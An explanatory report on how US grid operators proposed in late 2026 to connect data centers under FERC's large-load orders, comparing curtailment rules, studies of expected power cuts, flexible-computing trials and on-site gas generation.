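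PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21 but postponed the procurement. FERC Chairman Swett called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). By early November, PJM had a revised plan, which the consulting firm ICF believed reduced the risks to utilities, according to Howland.

PJM's revised purchase could be as small as the 630 MW that Jefferies analysts mentioned, because utilities now expect fewer large loads. If that forecast is right, about nine-tenths of the shortfall behind the original target will disappear without any new plants. But if more large loads arrive than utilities expect, PJM will have bought too little capacity and, without IRAS, will have no special authority to curtail data centers that haven't brought their own capacity.

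## How the rules would differ between regions

In November 2026, all six grid operators answered FERC with new proposals instead of defending their existing tariffs. Most of what they proposed follows FERC's suggestions and would let a data center connect sooner if it volunteered for power cuts. ISO New England (ISO-NE) went further by proposing to make new generating capacity a condition of firm service. A month earlier, FERC had refused to let PJM cut power to data centers that hadn't brought new capacity.

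### Why the answers came in November

The original deadline was August 17, but FERC had offered to pause the cases for up to 90 days while operators prepared section 205 proposals. New England's operator (ISO-NE) and the transmission owners' committee filed a joint motion for the full 90 days, and FERC granted it on August 14, according to ISO-NE's web page *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. The 90 days ended on a Sunday, so the new deadline was Monday, November 16.

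One reason to use the time this way is the "first wielder of the pen" advantage described in a presentation to the New England Power Pool (NEPOOL), an association of companies in the region's market. When a party files a design under section 205, FERC judges that design instead of writing its own.

*Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that draws on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the filing dates. ISO-NE filed on November 13. PJM, MISO, California's CAISO and New York's NYISO followed on November 16. SPP had until November 20 and filed three sets of documents on November 18 and 19. SPP's later filing probably explains why Patel (2026) counted only five operators in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, published in Power Magazine on November 19.

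### What the operators said about generation in July

FERC had also asked each operator to report by July 20 on how it would secure enough generation for large loads. According to a summary by lawyers for NEPOOL, all six operators gave much the same answer. They considered their existing markets and processes sufficient for the near term, but thought the speed, size and concentration of new large loads required new tools.

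That answer fits poorly with PJM's situation, since its capacity auction had closed on July 7 almost 7,000 MW short. PJM (2026) pointed to several faster routes for new plants that FERC had already approved. Besides the expedited track, they include transferring a retiring plant's connection rights to its replacement and using spare room in an existing plant's connection. These routes shorten the wait for a connection, but they give developers no incentive to build beyond what the capacity price already provides.

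New York's shortage is further off. Walton (2026), in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*, reported in November that NYISO expects to be about 225 MW short in 2033 and 1,850 MW short by 2036. The 2033 shortfall is less than the demand of one 300 MW data center, so a single large project could make the shortage start sooner, or leave the date unchanged if it brought its own power plant.

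New England has few large data centers so far, but its grid operator, ISO-NE, proposed the strictest rules. In July, it said it expected to require large loads to bring their own generation and to stop buying capacity for them through the regional market (ISO-NE, 2026). ISO-NE can write these rules before many data centers arrive, while PJM is trying to change the terms for projects developers have already planned.

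### Cuts triggered by a price

Four of the operators would tie cuts in non-firm service to the wholesale price of power, which grid operators calculate separately for each point on the network every few minutes. The price at a data center's location rises when the whole region is short of generation, and also when a congested line keeps cheaper power out of the area. A single price limit can therefore cover shortages of both generation and transmission.

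In ISO-NE's plan, the limit is $250 per megawatt-hour. When the local price exceeds it, the operator would "re-dispatch" all or part of a non-firm load, turning it down much as it adjusts a power plant's output. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports that prices in the region now exceed $250 in about 1 percent of hours, or roughly 88 hours a year. That share could grow if data centers arrive faster than new supply.

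Gayed gives price limits of $200 for NYISO, $100 for MISO and $25 for SPP. The SPP figure seems too low to be a plain cutoff, because wholesale power often costs more than $25 per megawatt-hour on an ordinary day, and a data center would have to stop for much of the year. SPP may be applying the figure to something narrower, such as the part of the price that comes from congestion.

A data center's owner can use past prices at a site to estimate how often a given price limit would have caused cuts. But a high price does not always mean the grid is in danger, because gas may just be expensive that week. A data center on a $100 limit would then lose power that the grid could have delivered safely, and other customers would benefit from lower prices.

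PJM set no such price. It would order cuts itself, and customers on its flexible services would have five minutes to comply. A 300 MW site with 100 MW of non-firm service would have to shed 20 MW a minute, which batteries or quick-starting generators could cover. According to Gayed, PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after the first missed order and end it after the second.

PJM proposes to offer its interim service and both kinds of contract demand service to any qualifying large load, whether or not it has its own generation, a point FERC's June orders had left open. If FERC approves, the 300 MW site with no plant of its own could take 200 MW of firm service and 100 MW of non-firm service.

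| Operator | When it would cut non-firm service | How it treats new generation for a load | Must a data center bring generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | On PJM's order, within five minutes | Studies it in the same one-year review as the load | No |
| MISO | Price above $100 per MWh | Offers a 120-day joint study for loads above 200 MW | No |
| SPP | Price above $25 per MWh | Offers a 90-day study for plants near the load | No, but every supplier must secure capacity for its customers |
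| ISO-NE | Local price above $250 per MWh | Requires new capacity before firm service starts | Yes, for firm service |

New York and California are harder to compare with the other regions. NYISO's price limit makes its approach to demand cuts similar to New England's. Gayed lists no price limit for CAISO, whose tariff lacks the standard firm and non-firm services that the other operators built their proposals on. In June, FERC asked both operators for a way to study plants that serve nearby loads.

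The proposals also differ in how strongly they discourage speculative requests. MISO would charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and require customers to pay for their upgrades even if they never build their projects. ISO-NE would charge a $50,000 fee and require a $150,000 study deposit. For a 300 MW project, even MISO's fee is only about $830 per megawatt, so the obligation to pay for upgrades is likely to deter far more speculation than the fee.

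### New England's condition on firm service

ISO-NE defines a large load as a commercial or industrial customer at one site with a peak of at least 50 MW, connected above 60 kV. FERC suggested nearly the same definition, but with 69 kV instead of 60 kV. Such a customer could take firm, interim or non-firm service. For firm service, the upgrades must be finished and the data center must have new capacity assigned to it. ISO-NE calls this capacity rule "bring your own new capacity", as PJM did before it.

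A data center that brings no capacity could still connect on interim or non-firm service. The interim service would last seven years or until the upgrades are finished, whichever is longer. ISO-NE would leave these loads out of its installed capacity requirement, the amount of capacity it buys for the region, so other customers would not pay for supply to serve them. Headwaters Wire reports that large loads could not subtract the output of their own generators from their demand. PJM would allow them to do so for up to 50 MW.

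FERC rejected PJM's version in October because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Opponents could raise both objections to ISO-NE's plan. Under that plan, a new 50 MW data center would need new capacity to get firm service, but a 40 MW one next door would not. New England's states also have as much authority over retail customers and power plants as the states in PJM.

ISO-NE has a better case than PJM in one respect, because data centers in New England would knowingly buy an inferior service and the operator would cut their power under the terms of that service. PJM would have left data centers on ordinary network service and then cut their power before that of other customers with the same service. FERC's standard form of network service has also long required suppliers to name the power plants that will serve their customers. It does not require those plants to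 be new, however, and most of the legal argument is likely to be about the word "new."

FERC may not have to decide the whole matter at once. ISO-NE's application and study process would start on June 1, 2027. ISO-NE plans to file the detailed capacity rules that same year, after more discussion with the region's companies and states. If the capacity rules come after June 1, the first applicants will not know what they have to bring to qualify for firm service.

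### PJM's one-year study of plants and loads together

Under its Fast Energization proposal, PJM would study power plants and large loads together instead of in separate processes. PJM (2026) says this would cut the projected time from two years to one, though the current process takes two years only when it runs on schedule.

The review would begin with quick rounds of screening, which would give developers and large customers an early estimate of the upgrades they would have to pay for. Those that chose to continue would have to put up money and show that their projects are ready, earlier and to a stricter standard than now. PJM would then study the remaining plants and loads in one model of the network.

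A joint study can reveal savings even when a plant and a data center have no contract with each other. Suppose a 300 MW data center and a 300 MW plant with different owners apply in the same year on the same side of a congested line. A joint study would show almost no change in the flow on the line. Load-limited connections offer this benefit only to a plant that ties its output to a particular customer.

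If a data center linked to a plant withdraws, the plant's power has to cross the line after all, and PJM may have to repeat part of the study and assign the plant an unexpected upgrade. Withdrawals are likely because many requests are duplicates. PJM is relying on the early payments to remove weak projects before the main study begins.

Unlike PJM, SPP studies each plant that serves a large load separately, in a 90-day process. This is faster for the applicant but leads only to a temporary connection with limited output. A plant that went through PJM's joint review could presumably sell to the whole region from the start.

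*MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (Howland, 2026) describes a third design, which MISO filed shortly before its main response to FERC. MISO would study a load of more than 200 MW and new generation together in 120 days if both are in the same local resource zone. These zones generally follow state lines, so the plant could be hundreds of miles from the data center. It would add capacity to the zone, but its power would still have to travel over the lines in between. MISO's rule is therefore better suited to a shortage of power plants than to a shortage of transmission lines, which SPP's limit of two substations would address better.

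### How PJM's plan answers the October rejection

In August, PJM asked for the right to cut power to new data centers that brought no capacity. Its November plan, as PJM describes it, does not include that right. Data centers willing to be flexible can choose a service that PJM may cut, and the rest can ask for firm service. This removes the main ground for a charge of discrimination, because customers' choice of service would determine who is cut first.

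The plan also stays closer to transmission service, which FERC regulates, and FERC itself had ordered the three flexible services. PJM would tell the states clearly which upgrades data centers cause and what those upgrades cost, and leave the states to add the costs to the data centers' bills. In August, PJM had wanted the states to choose which data centers would lose power.

To get this safer legal position, PJM gave up its answer to the shortage of power plants. A data center on a strong part of the network can still take firm service for its full demand without bringing any power supply of its own. PJM argues that its planners can influence only how quickly they study new resources. But saving a year on the study helps only if the developer then builds the plant.

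### What the 300 MW site would face

The 300 MW site without its own power plant, on lines that can carry 200 MW at peak, would get quite different terms in each region. In PJM, it could have 200 MW of firm service as soon as its supplier's request clears the study, and PJM would buy capacity for that part in its auction. Only the remaining 100 MW could be cut.

In New England, all 300 MW at the same site would be on interim or non-firm service until the site had new capacity. If prices at the site followed the regional pattern, the grid operator could cut its power in about 88 hours a year, possibly by the full 300 MW instead of 100 MW. The owner would need three times as much battery or generator capacity to keep the computers running through a 300 MW cut.

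In SPP, if the supplier already has enough plants for 200 MW, the site could take that part as firm service and the rest as interruptible service for up to seven years. If the supplier has none to spare, the whole site might start on interruptible service. SPP also proposes to cap what the region's customers contribute to a large load's upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million cap applies to any load above 50 MW. For the 300 MW site, that is about $83,000 per megawatt, and the supplier would presumably pay anything above the cap.

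### Texas makes some cuts compulsory

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid, and Texas regulates both the wholesale market and retail service on that grid. The state can therefore set rules for large customers there without first settling where federal authority ends. In June 2025 it enacted Senate Bill 6, which applies to customers with a demand of at least 75 MW at one site, though the Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower that threshold.

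The law requires any large load that connects after December 31, 2025 to have equipment that lets its utility cut its power during firm load shed, the forced disconnection of customers when the grid runs short. The utility must have this equipment in place before the site receives power. The law exempts certain critical customers, such as gas facilities that supply power plants. Other large loads cannot avoid the requirement by choosing another service or by bringing a power plant.

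Large loads must also disclose backup generators that can carry at least half of the site's demand but cannot send power to the grid. When ERCOT has used up most of its other tools in a shortage, it may direct these customers to switch to their generators or reduce their power use. A data center with enough backup power could keep computing throughout. The law creates a separate voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large loads to cut their demand before an emergency begins.

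The Texas duties are compulsory, but they apply late in an emergency. The first takes effect only when utilities are already disconnecting customers, while PJM's rejected plan would have cut data centers many steps earlier, before calling on customers who are paid to reduce their use. The first Texas duty is closer to the remote switch that FERC wants on every large load in the six regions than to PJM's plan. Senate Bill 6 does not require a data center to bring new generation.

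The Texas law does share the feature that hurt PJM most, a cutoff based on when a customer connects. A data center that opened in January 2026 must install the equipment, while an identical one that opened a month earlier does not have to. FERC has no authority over this cutoff because its standard on undue discrimination does not cover rates and service on the main Texas grid. FERC's rules for transmission service do apply in the parts of Texas that belong to SPP's and MISO's regions.

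Senate Bill 6 leaves many of the details to the Texas commission, which opened separate proceedings on connection standards, load forecasts, data centers that share a site with an existing power plant, and the voluntary program. The law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000 and makes customers disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. When a large load enters a new arrangement with an existing plant, the commission can require the load to cut its use, or the plant to supply the grid, during a shortage.

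### Where there is no grid operator

In most of the Southeast and much of the West outside California, utilities run their own transmission lines without a regional operator. The June orders do not apply there, so these utilities do not have to add the new services for flexible loads or study plants and loads together. They still have FERC tariffs with firm and non-firm transmission service. FERC Chairman Swett has left open the possibility of a later rule, which could cover these areas.

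A data center in these regions usually deals with one utility that owns the power plants, the transmission lines and the local network. If state regulators approve, the utility can plan a new plant for the data center and agree on cuts to its peak demand in the same contract. This avoids the division of authority that caused PJM's plan to fail. But the data center has only one seller, and other customers have to rely on state regulators to keep the cost of the new plant off their bills.

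### First objections and next steps

Companies that buy large amounts of power were early critics of PJM's plan. Miller (2026), director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues in the opinion article *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that a "mega queue" would slow both new generation and customers' connections. The objection is plausible if many data centers drop out late, because power plants would then have to wait while PJM repeated its studies. It is weaker if the early payments work as PJM intends.

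States and clean energy groups had already opposed MISO's joint study in October. *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan* (Howland, 2026) reports their complaints that the plan lacks protection for ratepayers and favors utilities that own power plants over independent producers. In most MISO states, such a utility is also the only company that may sell power to a data center. It can pair its own plant with its own customer, while an independent producer must first reach an agreement with the utility.

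PJM's promise to show states the cost of upgrades is unlikely to satisfy the consumer advocates who complained in July that FERC had not settled who pays. The advocates would get better figures, but each state would still have to act on them.

FERC normally has 60 days to act on a section 205 filing, which for most of these proposals would mean mid-January 2027. PJM asked FERC to allow 60 days for comments alone, until about January 15, and to issue an order within 120 days, by about March 16. PJM also said it would keep talking to its members and might improve the proposal after filing.

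FERC can accept a proposal, reject it, or suspend it for up to five months while it examines disputed terms, as it did with PJM's backstop procurement. It may suggest changes, but under section 205 it cannot replace the operator's plan with a substantially different one unless the operator consents. To do that, it would have to return to the show cause cases. The new proposals were meant to make that unnecessary, as National Law Review explains, but if FERC rejected one, it would have to set the rules itself.

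## How often cuts would come and how computing can be reduced

Before agreeing to curtailment, a data center's owner needs to know how many hours of cuts to expect each year, and how deep and long they will be. Grid operators have promised little about any of these. Researchers have estimated the cuts by adding new load to models of existing grids, and several companies have tested how far a data center can reduce its power use by slowing, delaying or moving its computing.

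### The Duke University estimate

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, asked how much new load US grids could take without new power plants if that load accepted occasional cuts. Their Duke University study covers 22 grid areas that together serve 95 percent of the country's peak demand. For each area, the team took hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 and treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and cut whatever exceeded the limit:

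Cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit (or zero, if the result is negative)

Suppose an area has a limit of 100 GW and gains 5 GW of data centers. The data centers have to give up 2 GW when other customers use 97 GW, and all 5 GW when other customers use 100 GW.

The team raised the new load until the cuts averaged a chosen share of the energy it could use in a year.

| Share of the new load's annual energy cut | New load, all areas | New load, PJM | Hours with a cut per year | Average length of a cut |
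|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

If all new loads shared the cuts equally, a 300 MW data center at the 0.5 percent level would lose 13,140 MWh over 177 hours, an average of 74 MW during those hours. Across the study, the new load could keep at least half its power in 88 percent of the hours with a cut.

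Even these figures are below the roughly 31 GW by which PJM expects its peak to grow between 2024 and 2030. According to the study, there is room for 23.6 GW if data centers give up 1 percent of their energy. Growth since 2024 has presumably used some of that room.

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate. They left out transmission lines, and a data center that never raises the region's peak could still overload the line to its own substation. They also left out the time power plants need to start up or change their output. But the estimate may be too low because they did not count the reserves that grids hold above their record demand, though part of those reserves has to cover breakdowns.

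The Duke method also assumes that a grid runs short only when demand is near its record. *Flexibility by force*, by Sightline Climate, reports that a heat wave reached PJM in May 2026 while just over 20 percent of its generating capacity was down for maintenance. PJM forecast demand above 135 GW and expected to have only 5.8 GW in reserve. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy gave PJM permission to curtail data centers and other large users. Demand was 2 GW below the forecast, and the data centers stayed online. But 135 GW is about 20 GW less than PJM's expected summer peak, so the Duke method would have shown plenty of room for new load that day.

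### How deep and how long

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) argue in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* that annual totals are a poor guide, because a cut of 0.25 percent of a year's energy could be one complete outage of 22 hours or 175 hours in which a data center cuts its load by an eighth. Johnson and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research with and for utilities. The team's model divides the country into 16 regions and keeps power plants and batteries at their 2024 levels. It adds between 10 and 150 GW of new load, placed wherever it would need the fewest cuts.

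| New load nationwide | Average hours with a cut per year | Average number of cuts | Longest cut in any region | Regions that need a cut deeper than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 16 | 7 | 8 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 146 | 33 | 43 hours | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 459 | 72 | 137 hours | 15 of 16 |

At 100 GW, the new load loses about 0.5 percent of its energy, much as in the Duke study. But in nearly every region it has to give up more than nine-tenths of its power in at least one hour of the year. This follows from the formula above, which leaves no power for the new load when other customers use all that the grid can supply. At 100 GW there are only about three such hours a year on average, but a data center has to shut down or supply its own power during them.

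In the Duke results for 98 GW, 71 of the 177 hours require data centers to cut more than a quarter of their load. The grid would have room for far fewer data centers if they could never cut that deeply. This undermines the popular claim, made in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025), that cutting roughly a quarter of their load for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 GW. The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, NVIDIA and others launched in September 2026, also uses a figure of about 100 GW.

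The length of a cut matters most for batteries. Suppose the 300 MW site has to give up 100 MW for 60 hours a year. If the 60 hours come as 30 cuts of two hours each, a 200 MWh battery can cover them all, provided it recharges in between. If they come as one continuous cut during a cold spell, the site needs 6,000 MWh, or 30 times as much storage. Computing work is also easier to delay for two hours than for two and a half days.

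Cold spells are the most likely cause of very long cuts, because they raise heating demand for days and can disable gas plants at the same time. Johnson and colleagues used only 2024 weather and did not model sudden plant failures, so their results probably understate this risk. For this and similar reasons, they describe their estimates of how much new load the grid can take as upper bounds. But they also assumed that no region had spare capacity in 2024, and a region that did could take more load than this assumption allows.

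Virginia would face more cuts if new data centers are built where developers have announced projects. Johnson and colleagues found that no region had to cut more than 0.1 percent of the new load's energy when 49 GW was placed where their model found the most room. Placing the same 49 GW at the announced locations raised the share in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, from less than 4 GW to about 13 GW. New data centers in that region would then face more than 550 hours of cuts a year, in 88 separate events.

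### Estimates for PJM and for single sites

National models leave out the local lines that often determine whether a data center can connect. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) used a PJM utility's own network data to test six possible sites, each with a 500 MW data center that would draw at most 435 MW. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. Four sites needed cuts, while the two near large power plants and high-capacity lines needed none.

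| Site | Firm power available | Largest cut | Hours with a cut per year | Longest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 109 MW | 7 | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 113 MW | 11 | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 121 MW | 13 | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 281 MW | 35 | 16 hours |

These cuts come from transmission limits alone. The team estimates that a regional shortage of generation would add about 32 hours a year, in two or three events of up to 16 hours, mostly in extreme weather. That brings the total for a constrained site to about 40 to 70 hours a year, so the 60 hours assumed earlier for the 300 MW site is reasonable for an ordinary year. But the team studied each site as if it were the only new one, so two data centers that rely on the same spare capacity would each face more cuts than the table shows.

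Muthiah and Parmar of the consulting firm ICF estimate in Utility Dive that PJM can support about 13.5 GW of new firm load by 2030, plus another 30 GW of flexible load. The flexible customers would face cuts in about 80 hours a year on average. In most of ICF's scenarios they would face very few, but in extreme conditions the total could exceed 300 to 400 hours, not counting any cuts caused by local lines. An owner who plans backup for the average could therefore have far too little in an extreme year.

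Data center companies want contracts to cap the number of hours their power can be cut each year. Utilities and consumer groups object that once a data center reached its cap, any remaining shortage would fall on homes and businesses. Both sides have a point, since somebody has to bear the risk of an extreme year. Construction Dive reports a related dispute over control between cautious utilities and data center operators in a hurry to connect.

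Newer research tries to study the power network and the computing together. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) models how much data center load a network can serve and still survive the loss of any one line. That amount rises if batch work can be delayed, and the gain depends on how long the work can wait. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) points out that studies of spare capacity do not show where flexibility is needed on a network, or when the plants and lines that flexibility postpones would otherwise have been built.

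EPRI's *A Proposed Framework to Assess Headroom for Integrating Data Centers* recommends that planners use a fuller method that combines the probability of a shortfall with an hourly simulation of the network. For a single site, such a study is a much better guide than a national total.

### Ways to use less power

A data center without generators has six main ways to draw less power from the grid. The entries below show typical behavior, and actual values depend on the site and its workload.

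| Method | How fast | How long | How much | Cost to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping chip power | Seconds | Hours | Part of each chip's draw | Jobs run slower |
| Pausing training | About a minute, after saving progress | Hours or more | Most of the paused job's draw | The run finishes later |
| Delaying batch work | At once, if the job has not started | Until its deadline | The batch share of the load | Results arrive later |
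| Moving requests to another site | Minutes | As long as the other site has spare chips | Limited by those spare chips | Slightly slower replies |
| Adjusting cooling | Minutes | Until the equipment gets too warm | Part of the cooling load | None, within temperature limits |
| Batteries | Seconds | Often about four hours | Whatever the owner installs | None |

Most of the power in an AI data center goes to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the calculations. An operator can cap the power each GPU draws, and the chip lowers its voltage and speed to stay under the cap. In Emerald AI's Phoenix trial, described below, jobs slowed only a little when the cap was near the chip's 400-watt rating and much more as the cap fell further. Some training jobs slowed more than fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or inference (using a model to produce answers).

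Pausing saves more power than capping. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so an operator can stop a training job and restart it later, or move it to fewer chips, without losing much progress. Colangelo and colleagues treat the overhead as negligible because cuts are rare and training often runs for days or weeks.

Batch work, such as running a model over a large set of documents, has a deadline but nobody waiting for each answer, so an operator can start it later. This works only if the site has spare chips afterward. A data center that normally runs at full capacity has none, so the delayed work displaces other work. If the site does have spare chips, its demand may jump when the cut ends, which could bring back the shortage if many sites do the same.

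Interactive requests cannot wait, but another data center may be able to answer them. The receiving site needs idle chips and a copy of the same model, and the extra distance adds a little delay. Moving requests also moves their demand for power, so a transfer from northern Virginia to Chicago helps if power lines in Virginia are full. Both places are in PJM, however, so the transfer does not ease a shortage of generation across PJM.

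Cooling has accounted for 30 to 40 percent of data center energy use, according to an EPRI estimate that Norris and colleagues cite. An operator can chill a building before a cut and then let the temperature rise during it. This helps least on hot afternoons, when the equipment needs the most cooling and the grid is often under strain. Reducing computing also reduces the power needed for cooling, after a short lag.

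Batteries let a data center draw less power from the grid without reducing its computing. To replace 100 MW for four hours, the 300 MW site needs a 400 MWh battery, which must recharge before the next cut. Most data centers already have batteries, but these usually last only minutes, long enough for backup generators to start.

Brancucci and colleagues show how quickly a long cut exhausts a battery. At Hare, the longest cut required 2,299 MWh over 16 hours. The cheapest set of equipment for handling the site's transmission limits included a 155 MW, 620 MWh battery, which holds about a quarter of that energy. On-site gas generation and reduced computing supplied the rest. At Koala, reduced computing alone could cover every cut, but only by using the full 25 percent reduction the team assumed, leaving no margin for error.

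### Why some computing is harder to cut

A company that trains its own models on its own chips can decide when to slow down. Training then takes longer and expensive chips do less work, but no outside customer notices. Bitcoin mining is even easier to slow because nobody is waiting for a particular result. Norris and colleagues cite a mining company in Texas that at times cut its load by 95 percent.

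Inference accounts for about 60 percent of an AI model's annual energy use and training for 30 to 40 percent, according to EPRI estimates in the same study. Much inference serves people who expect an answer within seconds. Its power use also follows their daily habits, so it may be high in the same hours as that of homes and offices. If the industry builds fewer new models and uses existing ones more, it will be able to postpone less of its load.

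If work that can wait and its cooling account for half of the 300 MW site's load, the operator has to cut that work by two-thirds to save 100 MW, which will probably mean pausing some jobs entirely. If only 30 percent of the load can wait, stopping all of it saves 90 MW, and the site needs a battery or another method for the remaining 10 MW.

Companies that rent out space or computers cannot freely interrupt their customers' jobs. In some data centers, the building's owner leases space to several companies that run their own computers. The owner is responsible for the grid connection but cannot pause its tenants' jobs. A cloud company has more control over its machines, but it often cannot tell which of its customers' jobs are urgent, and it is bound by contract to provide a certain level of service. Both would have to offer customers something, such as a lower price, in return for accepting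 interruptions.

Past programs have not always attracted enough participants. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* cites Order No. 2222, a FERC rule that opened wholesale markets to groups of small resources such as home batteries. After five years, the solar and storage taking part amounted to less than 0.2 percent of peak load in the cases the consultancy examined. The comparison is imperfect because a homeowner earns little from taking part, whereas a data center might open years earlier by doing so. Still, data centers have rarely been interested in payments for reducing demand. Norris and colleagues attribute this partly to modest payments and the penalties data centers face for failing their customers.

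### Field trials of flexible computing

Emerald AI, which makes software to control data center power use, ran the best-known trial, in Phoenix in May 2025. It worked with Oracle, NVIDIA and the local utility, Salt River Project, through DCFlex, an EPRI program that tests flexible data centers. The software controlled 256 GPUs, which together draw about 102 kilowatts (kW) at their rated 400 watts each.

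On two days of high demand, the cluster cut its power by 25 percent for three hours, taking 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. In a reenactment of a 2020 emergency in California, it cut its power by 15 percent and then another 10 percent. In all, the team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs.

Before the trial, the team assigned each job to one of four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier could not slow down, and the others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed over three to six hours. Every job stayed within its limit. In one mix, 14 of the 32 groups of chips were in the strictest tier, so the other 18 had to provide the entire reduction in power. But the team had measured each job's behavior in advance, which an operator serving unknown customers could not always do.

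A London trial in December 2025 removed that advantage. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*. It ran a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer GPUs for five days at a site run by the cloud company Nebius. The software had no advance information about which jobs would arrive or when they would finish. EPRI and National Grid, a British grid company, sent 22 sets of instructions, some without warning. These contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all.

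In one surprise test, the cluster cut about 30 percent of its power within 40 seconds. In others, it cut 40 percent in about a minute. Longer tests required cuts of 10 to 40 percent lasting two to ten hours, and high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed. But the cluster was running only training, fine-tuning and batch inference, not interactive services. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* adds that Nebius had taken the cluster out of active production for the test, so no paying customer's work was at risk.

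Williams and colleagues also tested moving interactive requests between Oracle data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with a 60 kW cluster of 80 GPUs. They capped the Virginia chips' power, reducing it over 15 minutes and holding the limit for three hours. Software sent some requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW, about 5 percent of the cluster's 60 kW. In Virginia, the average wait for the first part of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice. A benchmarking program generated the requests, so the trial did not test how a real service would perform during a sudden rush of users.

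The data center company Verrus relies on batteries for large cuts. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a demonstration with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory at a 70 MW data center testbed, using computers without GPUs, that included fast cuts and a switch to running apart from the grid. The load Verrus actually cut may have been much smaller than 70 MW. *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*, from Introl's industry blog, lists the system's specifications as a response within 10 seconds, a cut of up to 100 percent within a minute and about four hours on batteries.

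Google has gone beyond trials. Norris and colleagues list Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan among the places where it has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are under strain. These agreements are better evidence than a trial that a large company will accept cuts in normal business. However, Google has an advantage over many operators because it controls the chips, the software and much of the work.

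### From 130 kilowatts to 300 megawatts

The 300 MW site is about 2,300 times as large as the London cluster. If it ran thousands of unrelated jobs, the London results could scale fairly well. Its operator would have more jobs to choose from when cutting power, and small errors in predicting their power use would tend to cancel out. The 100 MW cut that PJM might order is a third of the site's load, which is less than the 40 percent cut the London cluster achieved. The cluster also responded in well under the five minutes that PJM allows.

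In a single enormous training run, the chips work in step and exchange results constantly, so slowing some of them slows the whole run. With only one job running, the operator cannot save power by slowing less urgent jobs first. It would have to cap the power of every chip or pause the run, and pausing could cause a sudden change in load large enough to disturb the grid.

The trials also measured only part of a site's power use. In Phoenix, the team measured the power used by the GPUs, and in London it also measured the power used by the computer racks. PJM would measure the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. If cooling takes 20 minutes to respond, a 33 percent cut in computing power will at first reduce the site's total power use by less than 33 percent. The data center operator would have to cut more computing at the start or use a battery to make up the difference.

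Johnson and colleagues found cuts of more than 90 percent in most regions, and the same site could face a full 300 MW cut in New England. None of the computing trials came close to reductions that large. An operator that had tested reductions of only 25 to 40 percent would need batteries or its own generation for the rest, or would have to shut the site down.

EPRI has developed Flex MOSAIC, a common way to describe these differences. It groups data centers into five classes according to how much notice they need, how deep, long and frequent their cuts can be, how fast they can change their draw and how often they are available. More than 50 organizations, including MISO and SPP, have signed a letter supporting it. A planner can then use the classes to check whether a data center that offers four-hour cuts is connecting to a line that needs sixteen-hour ones.

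The next large test is at Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia. NVIDIA, Emerald AI, EPRI and PJM announced it with the developer Digital Realty in October 2025. EPRI planned to test nearly 100 MW of flexible AI load there in late 2026. That load would be about 700 times the size of the London cluster and a third of the 300 MW site.

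## Generating power on site

A data center that must give up all 300 MW, or 100 MW for two days, needs generators or very large batteries. Some developers run the whole site on their own plant, permanently or until the grid connection is ready. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centers, totaling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The research firm Cleanview counts 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction, so construction has yet to begin on more than four-fifths of the announced capacity.

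### The main types of equipment

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, adding roughly 50% more power from the same fuel. Small turbines include aeroderivatives, which are jet engines adapted for power generation. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a ship's engine. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

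Efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that becomes electricity. Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 metric tons of carbon dioxide (CO2) per MWh of heat, so:

CO2 per MWh of electricity = 0.18 ÷ efficiency

The table gives typical values. The costs are rough levels for 2025 and have been rising.

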